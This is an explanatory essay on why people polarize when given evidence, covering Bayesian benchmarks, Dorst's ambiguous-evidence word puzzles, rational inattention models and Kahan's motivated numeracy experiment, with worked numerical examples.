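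| | Belief in warming, before | After | Trust in scientists, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No motive | 50% | 79% | 80% | 71% |
| Motive factor of 4 against warming | 20% | 48% | 80% | 57% |
| No motive, but a prior of 20% | 20% | 48% | 80% | 57% |

The person with the motive has no wish to think badly of scientists. Before the news, the motive doesn't affect trust, because the honesty of scientists has no bearing on whether the planet is warming. Once scientists have agreed that it is, the comfortable answer is plausible only if they are dishonest, so trust falls much further than it does for the person with the same information and no motive. Yet the sincere sceptic in the last row gives the same answers as the motivated person throughout. This makes it very hard to tell from changes in conservatives' distrust of climate scientists whether that distrust is motivated.

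### Ways to break the equivalence

The most direct test is to change the motive while keeping people's prior beliefs and information the same. At a 2024 conference, Merola argued in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that nobody had yet done this cleanly. Little and Nunnari's experiments come close by changing when people acquire a motive. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which someone learns two facts can't affect their final belief, because multiplying the same likelihood ratios in any order gives the same result. This holds however much the person trusts each source, so researchers don't need to know whom their participants trust.

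In Little and Nunnari's first study, 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans considered real state ballot measures that had drawn support and opposition from politicians in both parties. For each measure, participants saw an argument for or against it and some of the politicians on each side. Little and Nunnari randomly chose which party seemed to support the measure. Participants thought more highly of arguments that suited their existing opinion, and their own party's endorsement affected their voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable argument did. If party loyalty had distorted how people read the arguments, an endorsement should have had more effect when they saw it before the argument. It did not, although many researchers would have taken the first two findings as signs of motivated reasoning.

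The second study replaced party endorsements with an assignment to argue for or against a measure. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour ended up about 7 percentage points more likely to support the measure than those arguing against. The gap was nearly 12 points among people who knew their side from the start. This is good evidence that a motive can change how people take in information. It is less clear whether this applies to climate change, because the method only works for issues on which people don't already know where their party stands.

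Lilley and Wheaton (2024) also varied the motive, by giving some people a politically relevant fact and asking for their opinion, and asking others what they would think if the same fact were true. According to Little and Nunnari's summary of the results, people claimed to be quite open-minded about the hypothetical fact but changed their opinions less when it was real, particularly when it was unwelcome. A real fact gives people more reason to defend themselves, but it also lets them disbelieve the source. The hypothetical question tells them to assume the fact is true, so distrust could explain some of the difference.

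Researchers can address that problem by measuring trust and other auxiliary beliefs before they present the evidence. In the consensus experiment, they could have asked people how likely scientists would be to agree if the warming were real and if it were not. These answers would give a Bayesian benchmark for each person. If strong free-market supporters had said that scientists would agree whether or not the warming was real, but then lost confidence in warming on hearing that scientists did agree, their beliefs about scientists could not explain the change. Researchers can also send messages that carry no information about the source's honesty, as Thaler did on climate change and other topics. A person without a motive then has no reason to trust one message more than another.

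Measuring trust beforehand still doesn't explain where it came from, and a small bias years earlier may produce a large difference in trust. The economists Matthew Gentzkow, Michael Wong and Allen Zhang model this in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*. People in their model learn which sources are accurate by comparing the sources' reports with their own experience and reasoning. If that reasoning has a slight political slant that they don't notice, they can come to trust very different sources, even when everyone sees a wide range of them.

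For example, suppose a listener's hunches about political questions are right 55% of the time. The listener knows this but doesn't realise that the hunches also match one party's preferred answer 54% of the time. A radio commentator who always gives that party's answer, which is right half the time, therefore agrees with the listener on 54% of questions. A source that was right 90% of the time would also agree with equally accurate but unbiased hunches on 54% of questions (0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45), so the listener concludes that the commentator is right 90% of the time. A listener with an equally slight slant towards the other party agrees with the commentator on 46% of questions and concludes that the commentator is right only 10% of the time.

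More listening only makes both listeners surer of their views. If a researcher measured their trust in the commentator and then played them a new broadcast about the climate, their beliefs could move in opposite directions, with each change exactly matching that listener's Bayesian benchmark.

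## Word puzzles and evidence that is hard to read

An outsider who knows what evidence two people are about to see can sometimes predict that they will polarize. In the diagnosis example, anyone who had read the two test results could have predicted that one doctor's confidence in an L disease would rise and the other's would fall. The doctors couldn't have predicted this because they didn't yet know the results. The philosopher Kevin Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that Bayesian explanations of this kind are incomplete because people often know in advance which way their own opinions will move.

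### Predicting one's own change of mind

When people follow Bayes' rule, their prior equals the average of the posteriors they might end up with, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Philosophers call this the Reflection principle. Ruth, the neighbour who trusts the vaccine researchers, starts at 80% and thinks a reassuring report has a 71% chance of appearing. She would rise to 95% if it did and fall to 42% if it didn't, and the weighted average is 80%. If she expected to end up higher on average, she would have a reason to be more confident now.

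Everyday cases seem to violate this principle. Dorst once had Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* and Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* on the shelf, and could easily predict that reading Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and reading Piketty would make him less so. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study, and had no view on whether philosophers were right to distinguish statements true by meaning alone from those that depend on facts. Most Oxford students accepted the distinction, while most Harvard students rejected it. Choosing Oxford gave Cohen no evidence about the distinction, but he could then predict that he would accept it.

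One explanation is that people are gullible or conform. Dorst proves a theorem that limits the alternatives. Suppose an update is rational only if the person expects beforehand that it will leave them at least as accurate as they are now, whatever the question. A rational person can then expect their opinion to move in a known direction only if the evidence is ambiguous, by which Dorst means that it is rational to be unsure how to respond to it. Weak evidence need not be ambiguous. A red marble drawn from one of two urns may favour one urn only slightly, but anyone who knows what the urns contain can work out exactly how much.

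### Finding a word and not finding one

Dorst's main example is a puzzle in which people have a few seconds to decide whether a string with missing letters can form an English word. "P?A?ET" can form "planet", but "P?G?ER" can't form any word. People who find a word know the answer, but those who don't can't tell how much to doubt that one exists, because they may have missed an obvious one.

In the model, a woman called Haley sees a word puzzle that has a solution if a fair coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. She starts out 50% confident that there is a solution, and when there is one, she finds it half the time.

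| | Probability | Haley's posterior for heads | Posterior if "found nothing" is all she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 7/12 | 1/2 |

The last column is the ordinary Bayesian answer, which satisfies Reflection. Dorst thinks Haley also has some sense of whether the letters look as if they could form a word. If they do but she finds no word, her confidence in heads should rise to 2/3. But she can't be certain she has read this hint correctly, so whenever she finds no word, she doesn't know whether her confidence should be 1/3 or 2/3. Her expected posterior is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 7/12, or about 58%, so she can expect to become more confident of heads even though she knows the coin is fair.

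She can also expect to become more accurate, because she moves towards the truth in all three cases, though she moves further when there is a word than when there isn't. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a person's confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 if there is a word and 0 if there isn't. If Haley stayed at 50%, her error would always be 1/4. The ordinary Bayesian response reduces the average error to 1/6, and Dorst's response reduces it to 1/12.

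### Whether the shift is rational

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the ambiguity disappears once Haley has prior beliefs about everything she might notice. She can then estimate how often letters strike her as word-like when there is a word and when there isn't. That makes the impression ordinary evidence, and her expected posterior returns to 50%. The essay accepts that real people can't keep track of so many possibilities, but it counts any resulting predictable shift as irrational. Dorst's answer to this kind of objection is that it assumes people can always tell for certain what they have learned.

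That answer is reasonable, but Haley could do better without any such certainty. On the puzzles where she finds no word, her average confidence that there was one is 4/9, but only 1/3 of them had one. If she lowered each of these answers by 1/9, her average squared error on them would fall from 9/81 to 8/81. She could do this without knowing which puzzles had a word, as long as she knew that her confidence tends to be too high. Dorst argues that once she has finished a puzzle, she will expect lowering that answer to make her less accurate. This is true in the model, but before she starts, she can see that lowering all of these answers would make her more accurate on average.

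A reader's comment on the essay argues that a trader could make money from Haley. Before the puzzle, the trader would pay her 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. Afterwards, the trader would buy a ticket from her worth $1 if it landed tails, at the price she then thinks fair, which averages 42 cents. The two tickets would cost about 92 cents on average and together always pay $1.

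Dorst's conditions do rule out a guaranteed loss on bets whose terms are fixed in advance. If the trader always offered 42 cents for the tails ticket, Haley would sell it only when there was a word, and the ticket would be worthless. The conditions don't protect her against a trader who bases the price on her opinion. That trader would lose on some tosses but come out ahead over many. Haley's update therefore looks sensible for someone who can't fully read her own evidence, but she could do better by planning ahead.

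### How small shifts add up

One puzzle raises Haley's confidence in heads by about 8 percentage points on average. Suppose she does a hundred puzzles, each with its own coin. In a typical run she finds 25 words, misses 25, and sees 50 puzzles that have no solution. Her average confidence in heads is then about 58%, and since the coins are independent, she should be about 97% sure that more than half of them landed heads. At the start she would have been 46% sure of that, and she could have predicted the change. Someone whose puzzles had solutions when the coin landed tails would become just as sure that more than half landed tails.

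This creates a problem for Dorst's own standard of rationality. Someone who is 46% confident in a claim can't expect to become more accurate by ending up 97% confident almost every time. Dorst's solution is that after each puzzle Haley forgets the letters but remembers how confident she was. Without the letters she can't reconsider whether she read them properly, so she keeps that confidence and goes on to the next puzzle. She cares only about being accurate about the coins, and she expects each step to make her more accurate, although at the start she would have turned down the whole series. Dorst suspects that predictable polarization would become impossible if she also had to care about which opinions were rational. The defence therefore depends on her being entitled to ignore that question.

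Dorst applies the same reasoning to guns. Going to a liberal university made him better at recognising evidence that guns make people less safe, while an old friend in a conservative town became better at recognising evidence that they protect people. The two can often agree about a particular school shooting or act of self-defence. But neither can recall or discuss all the cases that shaped their general view, so they still disagree about whether guns make people safer.

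### The experiment with coins

To test whether ambiguity divides real people, Dorst recruited 250 people online, excluded 25 who failed attention checks, and asked the rest to rate their confidence about four coin tosses. Some saw word puzzles that had a solution if the coin landed heads, and their confidence in heads afterwards averaged 57.7%. Others saw puzzles that had a solution if the coin landed tails, and their confidence in heads averaged 36.3%.

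Two comparison groups saw marbles drawn from an urn instead. The urn held one black marble and one of another colour if the coin landed one way, and two non-black marbles if it landed the other way. A black marble showed how the coin had landed and any other marble was weak evidence, but neither was ambiguous. These groups ended at 54.6% and 48.1%, a gap of about 7 points, compared with 21 for the puzzles. Both tasks contained weak evidence, so the smaller gap with marbles counts against the idea that people divided only because they respond too little to weak evidence.

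People with puzzles moved towards the truth when there was a word and hardly moved when there wasn't, as Dorst expected. But a more specific prediction failed. In the model, people who find nothing should be 67% confident that there was a word if they have missed one, and 33% confident if there was none. Among participants who said they had found nothing, the averages were 42% and 39%, a difference that could easily be chance. Dorst noticed that many people who claimed to have found a word were not very sure of it, so he tried counting everyone below 100% confidence as having found nothing. The averages were then 52% and 45%, a clear difference, but he had not planned this analysis in advance.

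A simpler explanation is that people underestimate how good they are at word puzzles. Suppose someone finds half the words but expects to find only a quarter of them. After finding nothing, they would lower their confidence that there is a word too little, to 43%, and their average confidence across all puzzles would be 57%. This explanation doesn't require the evidence to be ambiguous, and people who know what is in an urn would not make the same mistake.

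The evidence on accuracy is also weaker than it looks. Dorst reports that squared error fell from about 0.25 to 0.17, but this compares the truth with each group's average answer. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 30 points, and including that spread adds about 0.08, which brings the typical squared error of a single answer back to about 0.25. By this measure, participants would have done just as well by answering 50% every time. This is a problem for a theory in which people divide because they are becoming more accurate.

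The experiment can't show that political opinions form in the same way. Dorst decided which side's evidence would be easy for each person to recognise, and four tosses are too few to test whether small shifts build up into near-certainty. He also acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether participants could have predicted their own shifts. He concludes only that real polarization might be rational.

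### Remembering only the interpretation

Haley forgets only the letters of each puzzle and remembers how uncertain she was about it. The people in Fryer and colleagues' model of double updating forget that uncertainty too, and remember only how they interpreted each unclear item.

In the paper's worked example, each clear item doubles or halves a person's odds that a claim is true. Unclear items are equally common whether the claim is true or false, so they carry no information. One person starts 75% confident in the claim and another starts at 25%. Both see three clear items in favour, two clear items against and five unclear ones. If they remembered everything accurately, they would ignore the unclear items and end at 86% and 40%. Instead, each stores an unclear item as support for whichever answer seems more likely at the time, and they end at 99.5% and 2% because every such interpretation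 counts their initial belief again. With clear items of this strength, two such people can become permanently certain of opposite answers if more than a quarter of the items are unclear.

The order of the items matters too. Someone barely above 50% who sees the two unfavourable items first will then read the unclear ones as unfavourable. An order effect is a sign that people have departed from Bayes' rule, but either limited memory or a motive can cause it.

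Fryer and colleagues defend this way of thinking as a consequence of having to act quickly. A person who must respond to each unclear situation immediately, and doesn't care much about the distant future, does nearly as well as possible by choosing the more likely interpretation. A very patient person should interpret unclear items at random for a while, to avoid getting stuck on a wrong answer.

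They tested the model on 608 people recruited online, who read six short summaries of published research on climate change and six on the death penalty. Participants rated each summary from −8 (strong evidence against the claim) to +8 (strong evidence for it), and gave their own opinion on a similar scale before and after. People at opposite ends of the opinion scale rated the same summary about one to two points apart. Bayes' rule also allows this difference, so testing for double updating requires looking at how beliefs change afterwards. Opinions on climate change became more spread out, but those on the death penalty showed no clear change.

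The paper also reports that more than half of the participants moved further from the average opinion. That figure, 55%, counts anyone who did so on at least one of the two topics. On each topic separately, 33% did. We would expect the same 55% if moving away on one topic were unrelated to moving away on the other. So there is no sign that particular people tended to polarize, and random variation in how people used the scale could explain much of the result. Fryer and colleagues say that a Bayesian could not have moved away from the average, but Bayesians who differ in their auxiliary beliefs could have.

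Among people who already agreed with a summary, those with stronger opinions rated it as stronger evidence. Among people who disagreed with it, the strength of their opinion made no clear difference. Participants seemed to overrate research they agreed with without underrating the rest. This pattern fits neither the model of Fryer and colleagues nor ordinary Bayesian updating, but they warn that the sample may have been too small to establish it.

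### Looking for flaws

Other experiments have found that people put the most effort into examining evidence they dislike, and some philosophers think this can be reasonable. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, imagines Cebes, a character in Plato, listening to Socrates argue that the soul is immortal. Cebes could reject the argument because he is sure its conclusion is false, which would be dogmatic. Or his doubts could lead him to examine it more closely and discover that a word changes its meaning halfway through. The flaw, rather than his disbelief, would then be his reason for rejecting the argument, and it would be just as good a reason if somebody else had found it.

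The same applies to research on the death penalty. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. A supporter accepts deterrence as the explanation and looks no further. An opponent looks for another explanation, finds a plausible one, and so has good reason to be less convinced by the data. Both have the same data, but Kelly counts the flaws and rival explanations a person has thought of as part of that person's evidence, so their evidence now differs. Each may be responding correctly to the evidence they have. This avoids the double counting in the 1979 experiment, because a flaw that someone discovers is new information and not just a consequence of their prior.

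Kelly limits this defence to people who don't realise that they examine one side more closely. Anyone who knows they do this should expect to find more flaws on that side, and ought to lower their confidence in the beliefs that benefit from the uneven scrutiny.

Dorst thinks it can also cover people who do realise, because looking for a flaw is like looking for a word. Finding one shows that it exists, while finding none leaves a person unsure what to think. In one example, a reader who is 25% confident that guns increase safety examines a study reporting that they do. The study has an even chance of containing a flaw. The claim is 20% likely to be true if the study is flawed and 30% likely if it isn't. With the same pattern of posteriors as in Haley's puzzle, the reader's expected final confidence is 24.2%. Shifts this small matter only over many studies.

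Dorst then simulated two groups who repeatedly chose whether to examine a study for a claim or a study against it. Everyone started out 50% confident in the claim and picked whichever study they expected would make them more accurate. The group that was better at finding flaws in studies against the claim ended at about 60% confidence on average, while the group that was better at finding flaws in studies for it ended at about 39%. The simulation shows that a preference for accuracy can lead people to examine one side more than the other, but only because Dorst gave the groups different skills. He has some evidence for that assumption, since people notice fallacies more easily in arguments whose conclusions they reject.

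Westfall, in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, doubts that the model fits such cases. A flaw is clear evidence against a study, while finding none is unclear evidence in its favour, and Westfall thinks this is the reverse of what Dorst needs. That would be right for studies the reader agrees with. But when a study opposes the reader's view, a flaw in it is clear support for that view, which is the imbalance Dorst needs. Kelly's limit is a harder problem for Dorst. Readers who know that failing to find a flaw leaves them too suspicious on average could correct for it, just as Haley could lower her answers.

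### Why people look where they do

In Dorst's simulation, people examine opposing studies because they expect to learn more from them. They might also do it because they want the studies to be wrong. Kelly discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick, who openly looked for flaws in arguments against knowledge and free will because he wanted to be able to conclude that people have both. Kelly argues that if Nozick found a real flaw, he had as good a reason to reject the argument as someone who had hoped it was sound. A directional motive can therefore push people toward opposite conclusions even if they correctly judge every flaw they find.

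The philosopher Emily McWilliams objects, in work that Westfall discusses, that evidence people ignore is still evidence they have. If they would have noticed a flaw in an agreeable study by thinking a little longer, and only lacked the wish to look, that flaw should count against their belief. Westfall replies that without some limit, this would make a belief unjustified whenever its evidence contained an overlooked flaw, however subtle. Westfall instead requires a minimum of scrutiny for all evidence and allows people to examine the evidence they doubt more closely. By this standard, someone who checks both sides but checks one harder can be justified, while someone who accepts every agreeable study at a glance is not.

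Dorst accepts that social groups reward their members for finding flaws in the other side's arguments. He maintains that each search for flaws is still arguably rational, because examining either study can be expected to improve accuracy. But this justifies only the individual searches. If people's friends decide which studies they examine, the friends also decide which conclusions they reach, and those conclusions are largely due to a motive.

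Researchers could separate the two explanations by making flaws easier to find in the study people agree with, for instance by teaching them about an error common in studies of that kind. People who choose what to examine in order to be accurate should then examine that study more often, while people who are protecting a belief should keep looking for flaws in the other one.

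## Choosing what to examine when attention is costly

In Dorst's simulation, people examine whichever study they expect to make their opinions more accurate. Economists who write about rational inattention assume a more practical aim. Because checking information takes time and effort, people look only for what could change a decision they have to make, and they stop once further checking isn't worth the effort.

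### Asking only one question

Suppose a reform is equally likely to be worth 0, 0.5 or 1 to everyone. Irene's present situation is worth 0.25 to her, and Oscar's is worth 0.75 to him. Each can pay an expert a small fee for a truthful answer to a yes-or-no question. Irene gains from the reform unless it is worth 0, so she asks whether it is worth 0. Oscar gains only if it is worth 1, so he asks whether it is worth 1.

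| True value of the reform | What Irene learns | Value she now expects | What Oscar learns | Value he now expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is worth 0 | 0 | It is not worth 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | It is not worth 0 | 0.75 | It is not worth 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | It is not worth 0 | 0.75 | It is worth 1 | 1 |

If the reform's true value is 0.5, Irene now expects 0.75 and Oscar 0.25, though both began at 0.5 and both got true answers. They have moved away from the truth in opposite directions, but each will still vote in their own interest, so a second question would waste money. Without any information, Irene would have supported the reform. Her question saves her 0.25 in the one case in three where the reform is worthless, and learning its exact value would save her nothing more.

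Irene can't predict which way her opinion will move. It falls to 0 one time in three and otherwise rises to 0.75, which averages 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires. But somebody who knew that the reform was worth 0.5 could predict both people's shifts before either had asked anything. Novák and colleagues call this "polarization ex-ante". In their full model, people can choose any kind of signal, however noisy, but each signal requires attention in proportion to the uncertainty it is expected to remove. On average, a person's opinion of a reform then rises if the reform is better than their present situation and falls if it is worse. Two people with the same prior therefore diverge whenever the reform's true value lies between the values of their present situations.

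An opinion that was good enough for one decision can mislead someone in the next. In an example from Novák and colleagues, a buyer has learned only that a phone isn't worth 0, so she expects it to be worth 0.75. Then a second phone that can't be worth more than 0.7 goes on sale, and she ignores it. In fact, the first phone is worth 0.5 and the second 0.7.

### The experiment with boxes and advisers

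Novák and colleagues tested the model on 85 volunteers in a laboratory at Columbia University in 2019. Participants chose between two boxes. One held a ball of known value, either 30 or 65 points. The other held a red, yellow or blue ball, each equally likely, worth 10, 50 or 80 points. Each point gave a one percent chance of winning $15.

Before choosing a box, participants picked one of two computerised advisers. Each adviser showed a black or white card, with probabilities that depended on the colour of the hidden ball. The experiment used 20 pairs of advisers, and each pair appeared both with the safe ball worth 30 points and with it worth 65. In 11 pairs, the better adviser depended on which value the safe ball had.

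In those pairs, when the safe ball was worth 30 points, participants chose the adviser suited to that value 66% of the time. When the safe ball was worth 65, they chose the same adviser 30% of the time. Someone who followed the model perfectly would have chosen that adviser 100% of the time in the first case and never in the second. In a separate task, participants estimated how likely each colour was after a given card from a given adviser. Their estimates were close to correct, though a little too cautious. From these choices and estimates, Novák and colleagues calculated that beliefs about the hidden ball's value diverged by 32% of the predicted amount. When they calculated this separately for each person, the average was 53%, with wide differences between people.

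This is good evidence that what people have to decide affects what they look up. The evidence that their beliefs diverge as a result is less direct. Novák and colleagues used choices from one task and beliefs from another to calculate how far apart the same people's beliefs would be under two values of the safe ball. They didn't observe beliefs diverging between two people with different prospects.

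Participants fell short of the prediction mainly because they preferred simple advisers, especially those who might identify a colour with certainty. When such an adviser was the better choice, 86% of participants picked it, but 46% still did when it was the worse choice. Risk aversion and mistakes about probability explained much less of the shortfall. Some participants nearly always chose the more useful adviser, others nearly always chose the simpler one, and a smaller group seemed to choose almost at random.

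### Reading only part of a report

People may also differ in how much of a single document they read. *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) gives an example in which two people guess whether a claim is true and win 1 point if they are right. One starts out 70% confident in the claim and the other 30%. A report on the claim has two parts. The first takes no effort to read and points to the correct answer 60% of the time. The second is right 80% of the time, but reading it takes effort equivalent to losing 0.1 points.

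Suppose the first part supports the claim and the second opposes it. After the first part, the believer is at 78% and the doubter at 39%. An unfavourable second part would take the believer to 47%, barely low enough to change their guess, so reading on is worth only about 0.02 points. A favourable second part would take the doubter to 72%, so reading on is worth about 0.19 points. Only the doubter reads on, and falls to 14%. The two have polarized, although both used Bayes' rule and agreed about how reliable each part was. If the believer had read the second part too, both would have become less confident in the claim.

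Vaccari proves that two people in this model can move in opposite directions only if one examines the whole signal and the other examines just its first part. The two parts must also conflict, and the second must be more informative. Since each part is right more often than not, they conflict less than half the time (44% in the example).

In the model, people can also have an unbiased reason to examine unwelcome evidence more closely. If the first part had opposed the claim, the believer would have read on and the doubter would have stopped. Evidence against a person's view moves their confidence closer to 50%, where a little more information could change their decision. But people who are nearly certain have no reason to read on. In the example, no one more than 86% confident would read the second part, however little effort it took and whatever the first part contained. In Taber and Lodge's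 study, by contrast, people with strong political opinions spent the most extra time on arguments they disagreed with. The comparison is imperfect because a strong opinion about gun control is not the same as certainty about a fact, but the finding fits a wish to refute those arguments better than it fits Vaccari's model.

People who read only part of the evidence could reach different conclusions until they read more. The difference can last if they prefer sources that are likely to agree with them, as in the model of Nimark and Sundaresan. This preference is compatible with Bayes' rule. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a claim and consults a source that endorses the claim 95% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The source will probably agree, but its agreement would raise their confidence only to 86%, while its disagreement would lower it to 33%.

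Even people who start out identical can split into two groups at opposite extremes, because different early signals send them in different directions and they then choose less informative sources as they become surer. Whether growing certainty always leads people to choose less informative sources depends on how the model measures the cost of attention. It always does if the cost depends on how much information a source could carry, but it may not if the cost depends on how much uncertainty the source removes, since that cost is low for someone who is already nearly certain.

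### Hedging against unknown probabilities

Baliga and colleagues propose an explanation that works even when people examine the same things. It relies on what economists call ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, which is unrelated to Dorst's ambiguous evidence. As before, a person has to predict a quantity that is either 0 or 1 and loses the square of the error.

Someone who simply wanted to keep the average loss low would predict their own degree of belief, such as 0.96 if they were 96% confident that the answer was 1. A person who dislikes unknown probabilities worries more about the answer that would cost them most. One version of the model has them keep this quantity as low as possible:

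belief in 1 × (expected loss if the answer is 1)² + belief in 0 × (expected loss if the answer is 0)²

For example, Clara gives odds of 27 to 1, or 96%, that the answer is 1. Without further information, her best prediction would be 0.75. This is less accurate if the answer is 1, but it limits her loss if it isn't.

Now suppose she sees a signal first. A high signal has a probability of 45% if the answer is 1 and 5% if it is 0, and the reverse is true of a low signal. A neutral signal appears half the time whatever the answer. Her best plan is to predict 0.97 after a high signal, 0.78 after a neutral one and 0.28 after a low one. She can go above 0.75 after a neutral signal because, if the answer were 0, there would be a good chance that she would see a low signal instead and make a lower prediction.

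When the neutral signal arrives, she loses that protection, and her expected loss if the answer is 0 rises from 0.39 under the plan to 0.61. If her odds stayed at 27 to 1, she would want to lower her prediction to 0.75. Keeping it at 0.78 is best only if her odds rise to about 44 to 1, a probability of 98%. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 27 would move from 0.25 to 0.22 in the same way, so a signal that favours neither answer pushes their best predictions apart.

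The argument gives a good reason for people's predictions to diverge, but it is less clear that their beliefs diverge too. In the model, a higher prediction always goes with a stronger belief, so the two diverge together. But beliefs move only because Baliga and colleagues assume that people update in whatever way keeps their original plan optimal. Under Bayes' rule, which rules out polarization here, Clara would stay at 27 to 1 and abandon the plan. She might also stay at 27 to 1 and still predict 0.78 because she had decided to. An observer who saw only her prediction could not tell whether her belief had changed, and would badly underestimate her confidence either way.

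Baliga and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people who abandon their plans do worse, judged from when they made them. They add that the effect remains even if people only partly keep to their plans. They apply the model to a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Darley and Gross, who led some participants to think a child came from a well-off family and others to think she came from a poor one. Everyone then watched the same film of the child getting some test questions right and others wrong. After the film, the first group rated her reading ability higher than before, and the second group rated it lower.

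The model can produce this result because people who start out alike but receive different early information can diverge after a neutral signal. A simpler explanation is that viewers interpreted unclear moments in the film to fit what they had heard about the child's family, as in the double updating that Fryer and colleagues describe. This explanation does not assume that viewers dislike unknown probabilities or planned their ratings in advance.

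### Whether they had the same information

Clara and her opposite see the same signal, whereas Irene and Oscar learned different facts, though they could have asked the same questions. If Irene and Oscar told each other what they had learned, they would both know that the reform is worth 0.5 and would stop disagreeing. Ruth and Daniel would gain nothing by doing the same, because they read the same vaccine report and disagree about whether the researchers are honest.

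Rational inattention explains how people diverge when the same information is available to them, but not how they diverge after taking in the same information. Novák and colleagues accept this limit and exclude experiments like the one on the death penalty, where participants can't choose their sources. They are less careful with a French study by Douenne and Fabre, which they call completely in line with their predictions. About 70% of households would have gained from a carbon tax reform, but only 10% of people approved of it. People also gave too much weight to information that they would be slightly worse off. Since the researchers supplied that information, a theory about which information people seek can't easily explain why they gave it too much weight.

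Vaccari's two readers are an intermediate case. A researcher who handed both of them the report might record that they had received the same evidence, but would need to test what each remembered from the second part to find out whether they had. Partial reading is a plausible explanation for why people disagree over a long newspaper article, but less so for the 1979 experiment, in which students had to rate each study and explain their ratings in writing.

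### Useful answers and pleasant answers

If attention is rational in this sense, people should choose what to examine based on the decision they face, not on how pleasant the answer would be. If Irene's present situation improved from 0.25 to 0.75, she should switch to Oscar's question even if her opinion of the reform stayed the same. If she were only looking to confirm what she already believed, she would have no reason to switch. Testing this outside the laboratory requires knowing both what people expect from a policy and how they value their present situation. Novák and colleagues note that most surveys don't cover both.

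Their experiment supports the decision-based account on this point. Participants changed advisers when the safe ball's value changed, even though the hidden ball's prospects stayed the same and a blue ball was always the best news. But they also gave some weight to good news. In another task, they put a price on advisers who could each identify one colour. They valued the adviser who could identify the blue ball about 3 points more than its usefulness could explain, and they were willing to pay for advisers who could not affect their choice.

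Another test is to make a source more accurate without making it harder to use. People who want to make a good decision should never like the source less for this. Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, models people who want to believe that the world is in a good state and know that this wish affects their beliefs. They find a more precise signal less attractive because uncertainty leaves them room to believe what they like. Avoiding a more accurate source that is no harder to use would therefore be a sign of a motive. But in the model, people who are unaware of this motive would not avoid the source, so the test would miss them.

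Some inattention is neither rational nor motivated. A study by Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner, described in the Berlin School of Economics' *When Confidence Limits Attention*, found that people often ignore useful information because they overestimate how accurate their beliefs are. In Vaccari's example, a reader who felt 90% sure when the evidence justified only 70% confidence would never read the second part. Skipping it would be a sensible way to save effort if the reader's confidence were justified.

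Politics is also a difficult case for the theory. If one citizen's opinion has no effect on policy, as Kahan argues, a voter who cared only about the outcome would have little reason to spend attention on even one question. The theory fits private choices better, such as whether to buy a new phone. If voters do research a reform, they may be deciding something else, such as which side to take among their friends. A decision about loyalty would then guide their attention, and the result could look just like motivated reasoning.

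## Skin cream, gun control and people who are good with numbers

If group loyalty decides how closely people look at evidence, those best at interpreting it might disagree the most. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* by showing people a small table of numbers that is easy to misread. Some participants read that the numbers came from a skin cream trial, and others that the same numbers came from a study of a gun law.

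### A table that misleads at first glance

The participants were 1,111 American adults. Those in the skin cream version read that researchers had given a new cream to some patients with a rash but not to others, and had counted how many in each group got better or worse over two weeks. About half of them saw the counts below. The last column gives the rates, which participants had to work out for themselves.

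| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The question was whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or to get worse, than those who didn't. The rates show that patients did worse with the cream, but two common shortcuts lead to the opposite answer. One is to compare 223 with 75, which ignores the patients who went without the cream. The other is to compare 223 with 107, which ignores that more than twice as many patients used it. The other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. In their version, 25% of patients got better with the cream and 16% without it, so the correct answer was that the cream helped.

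In the gun control version, the rows were cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns were cities where crime had fallen or risen. Kahan and colleagues again swapped the headings for about half the participants, so for some the correct answer was that crime was more likely to fall with a ban, and for others that it was more likely to rise.

Participants also answered nine word problems that measured their numeracy, which includes both mathematical ability and the habit of thinking carefully about numbers. They got 3.7 right on average.

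### What the numerate got right

Overall, 59% of people misread the table. In the skin cream version, party made no real difference. Numeracy helped, but only the top scorers did well. Of those who had solved at least seven of the word problems, 75% read the table correctly.

In the gun control version, liberal Democrats did better when the numbers showed that a ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the numbers showed that it increased crime. Using a statistical model, Kahan and colleagues estimated that among people who had solved three word problems, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics clashed with it. The estimated gap was 45 points among people who had solved seven.

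The next table shows why the gap grew. It gives the advantage, in percentage points, of someone with seven correct answers over someone with the same politics and three correct answers.

| | Correct answer fits their politics | Correct answer clashes with their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republican | 21 | 3 |

Numeracy helped people a lot when the correct answer was welcome, but did not detectably help when it was unwelcome. The two columns differ by about 20 points on average, which is how much the gap grew. This estimate is imprecise (plus or minus 16 points). Only about a tenth of the participants had solved seven or more problems, and they were spread over four versions of the table.

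### Why a wider gap pointed to a motive

Many commentators blame public disputes about science on a lack of skill. If they are right, the partisan gap should have been smallest among the people best able to read the table. Kahan and colleagues expected it to be largest among them because of what they call identity-protective cognition, a kind of motivated reasoning in which people protect the beliefs that mark them as members of their group.

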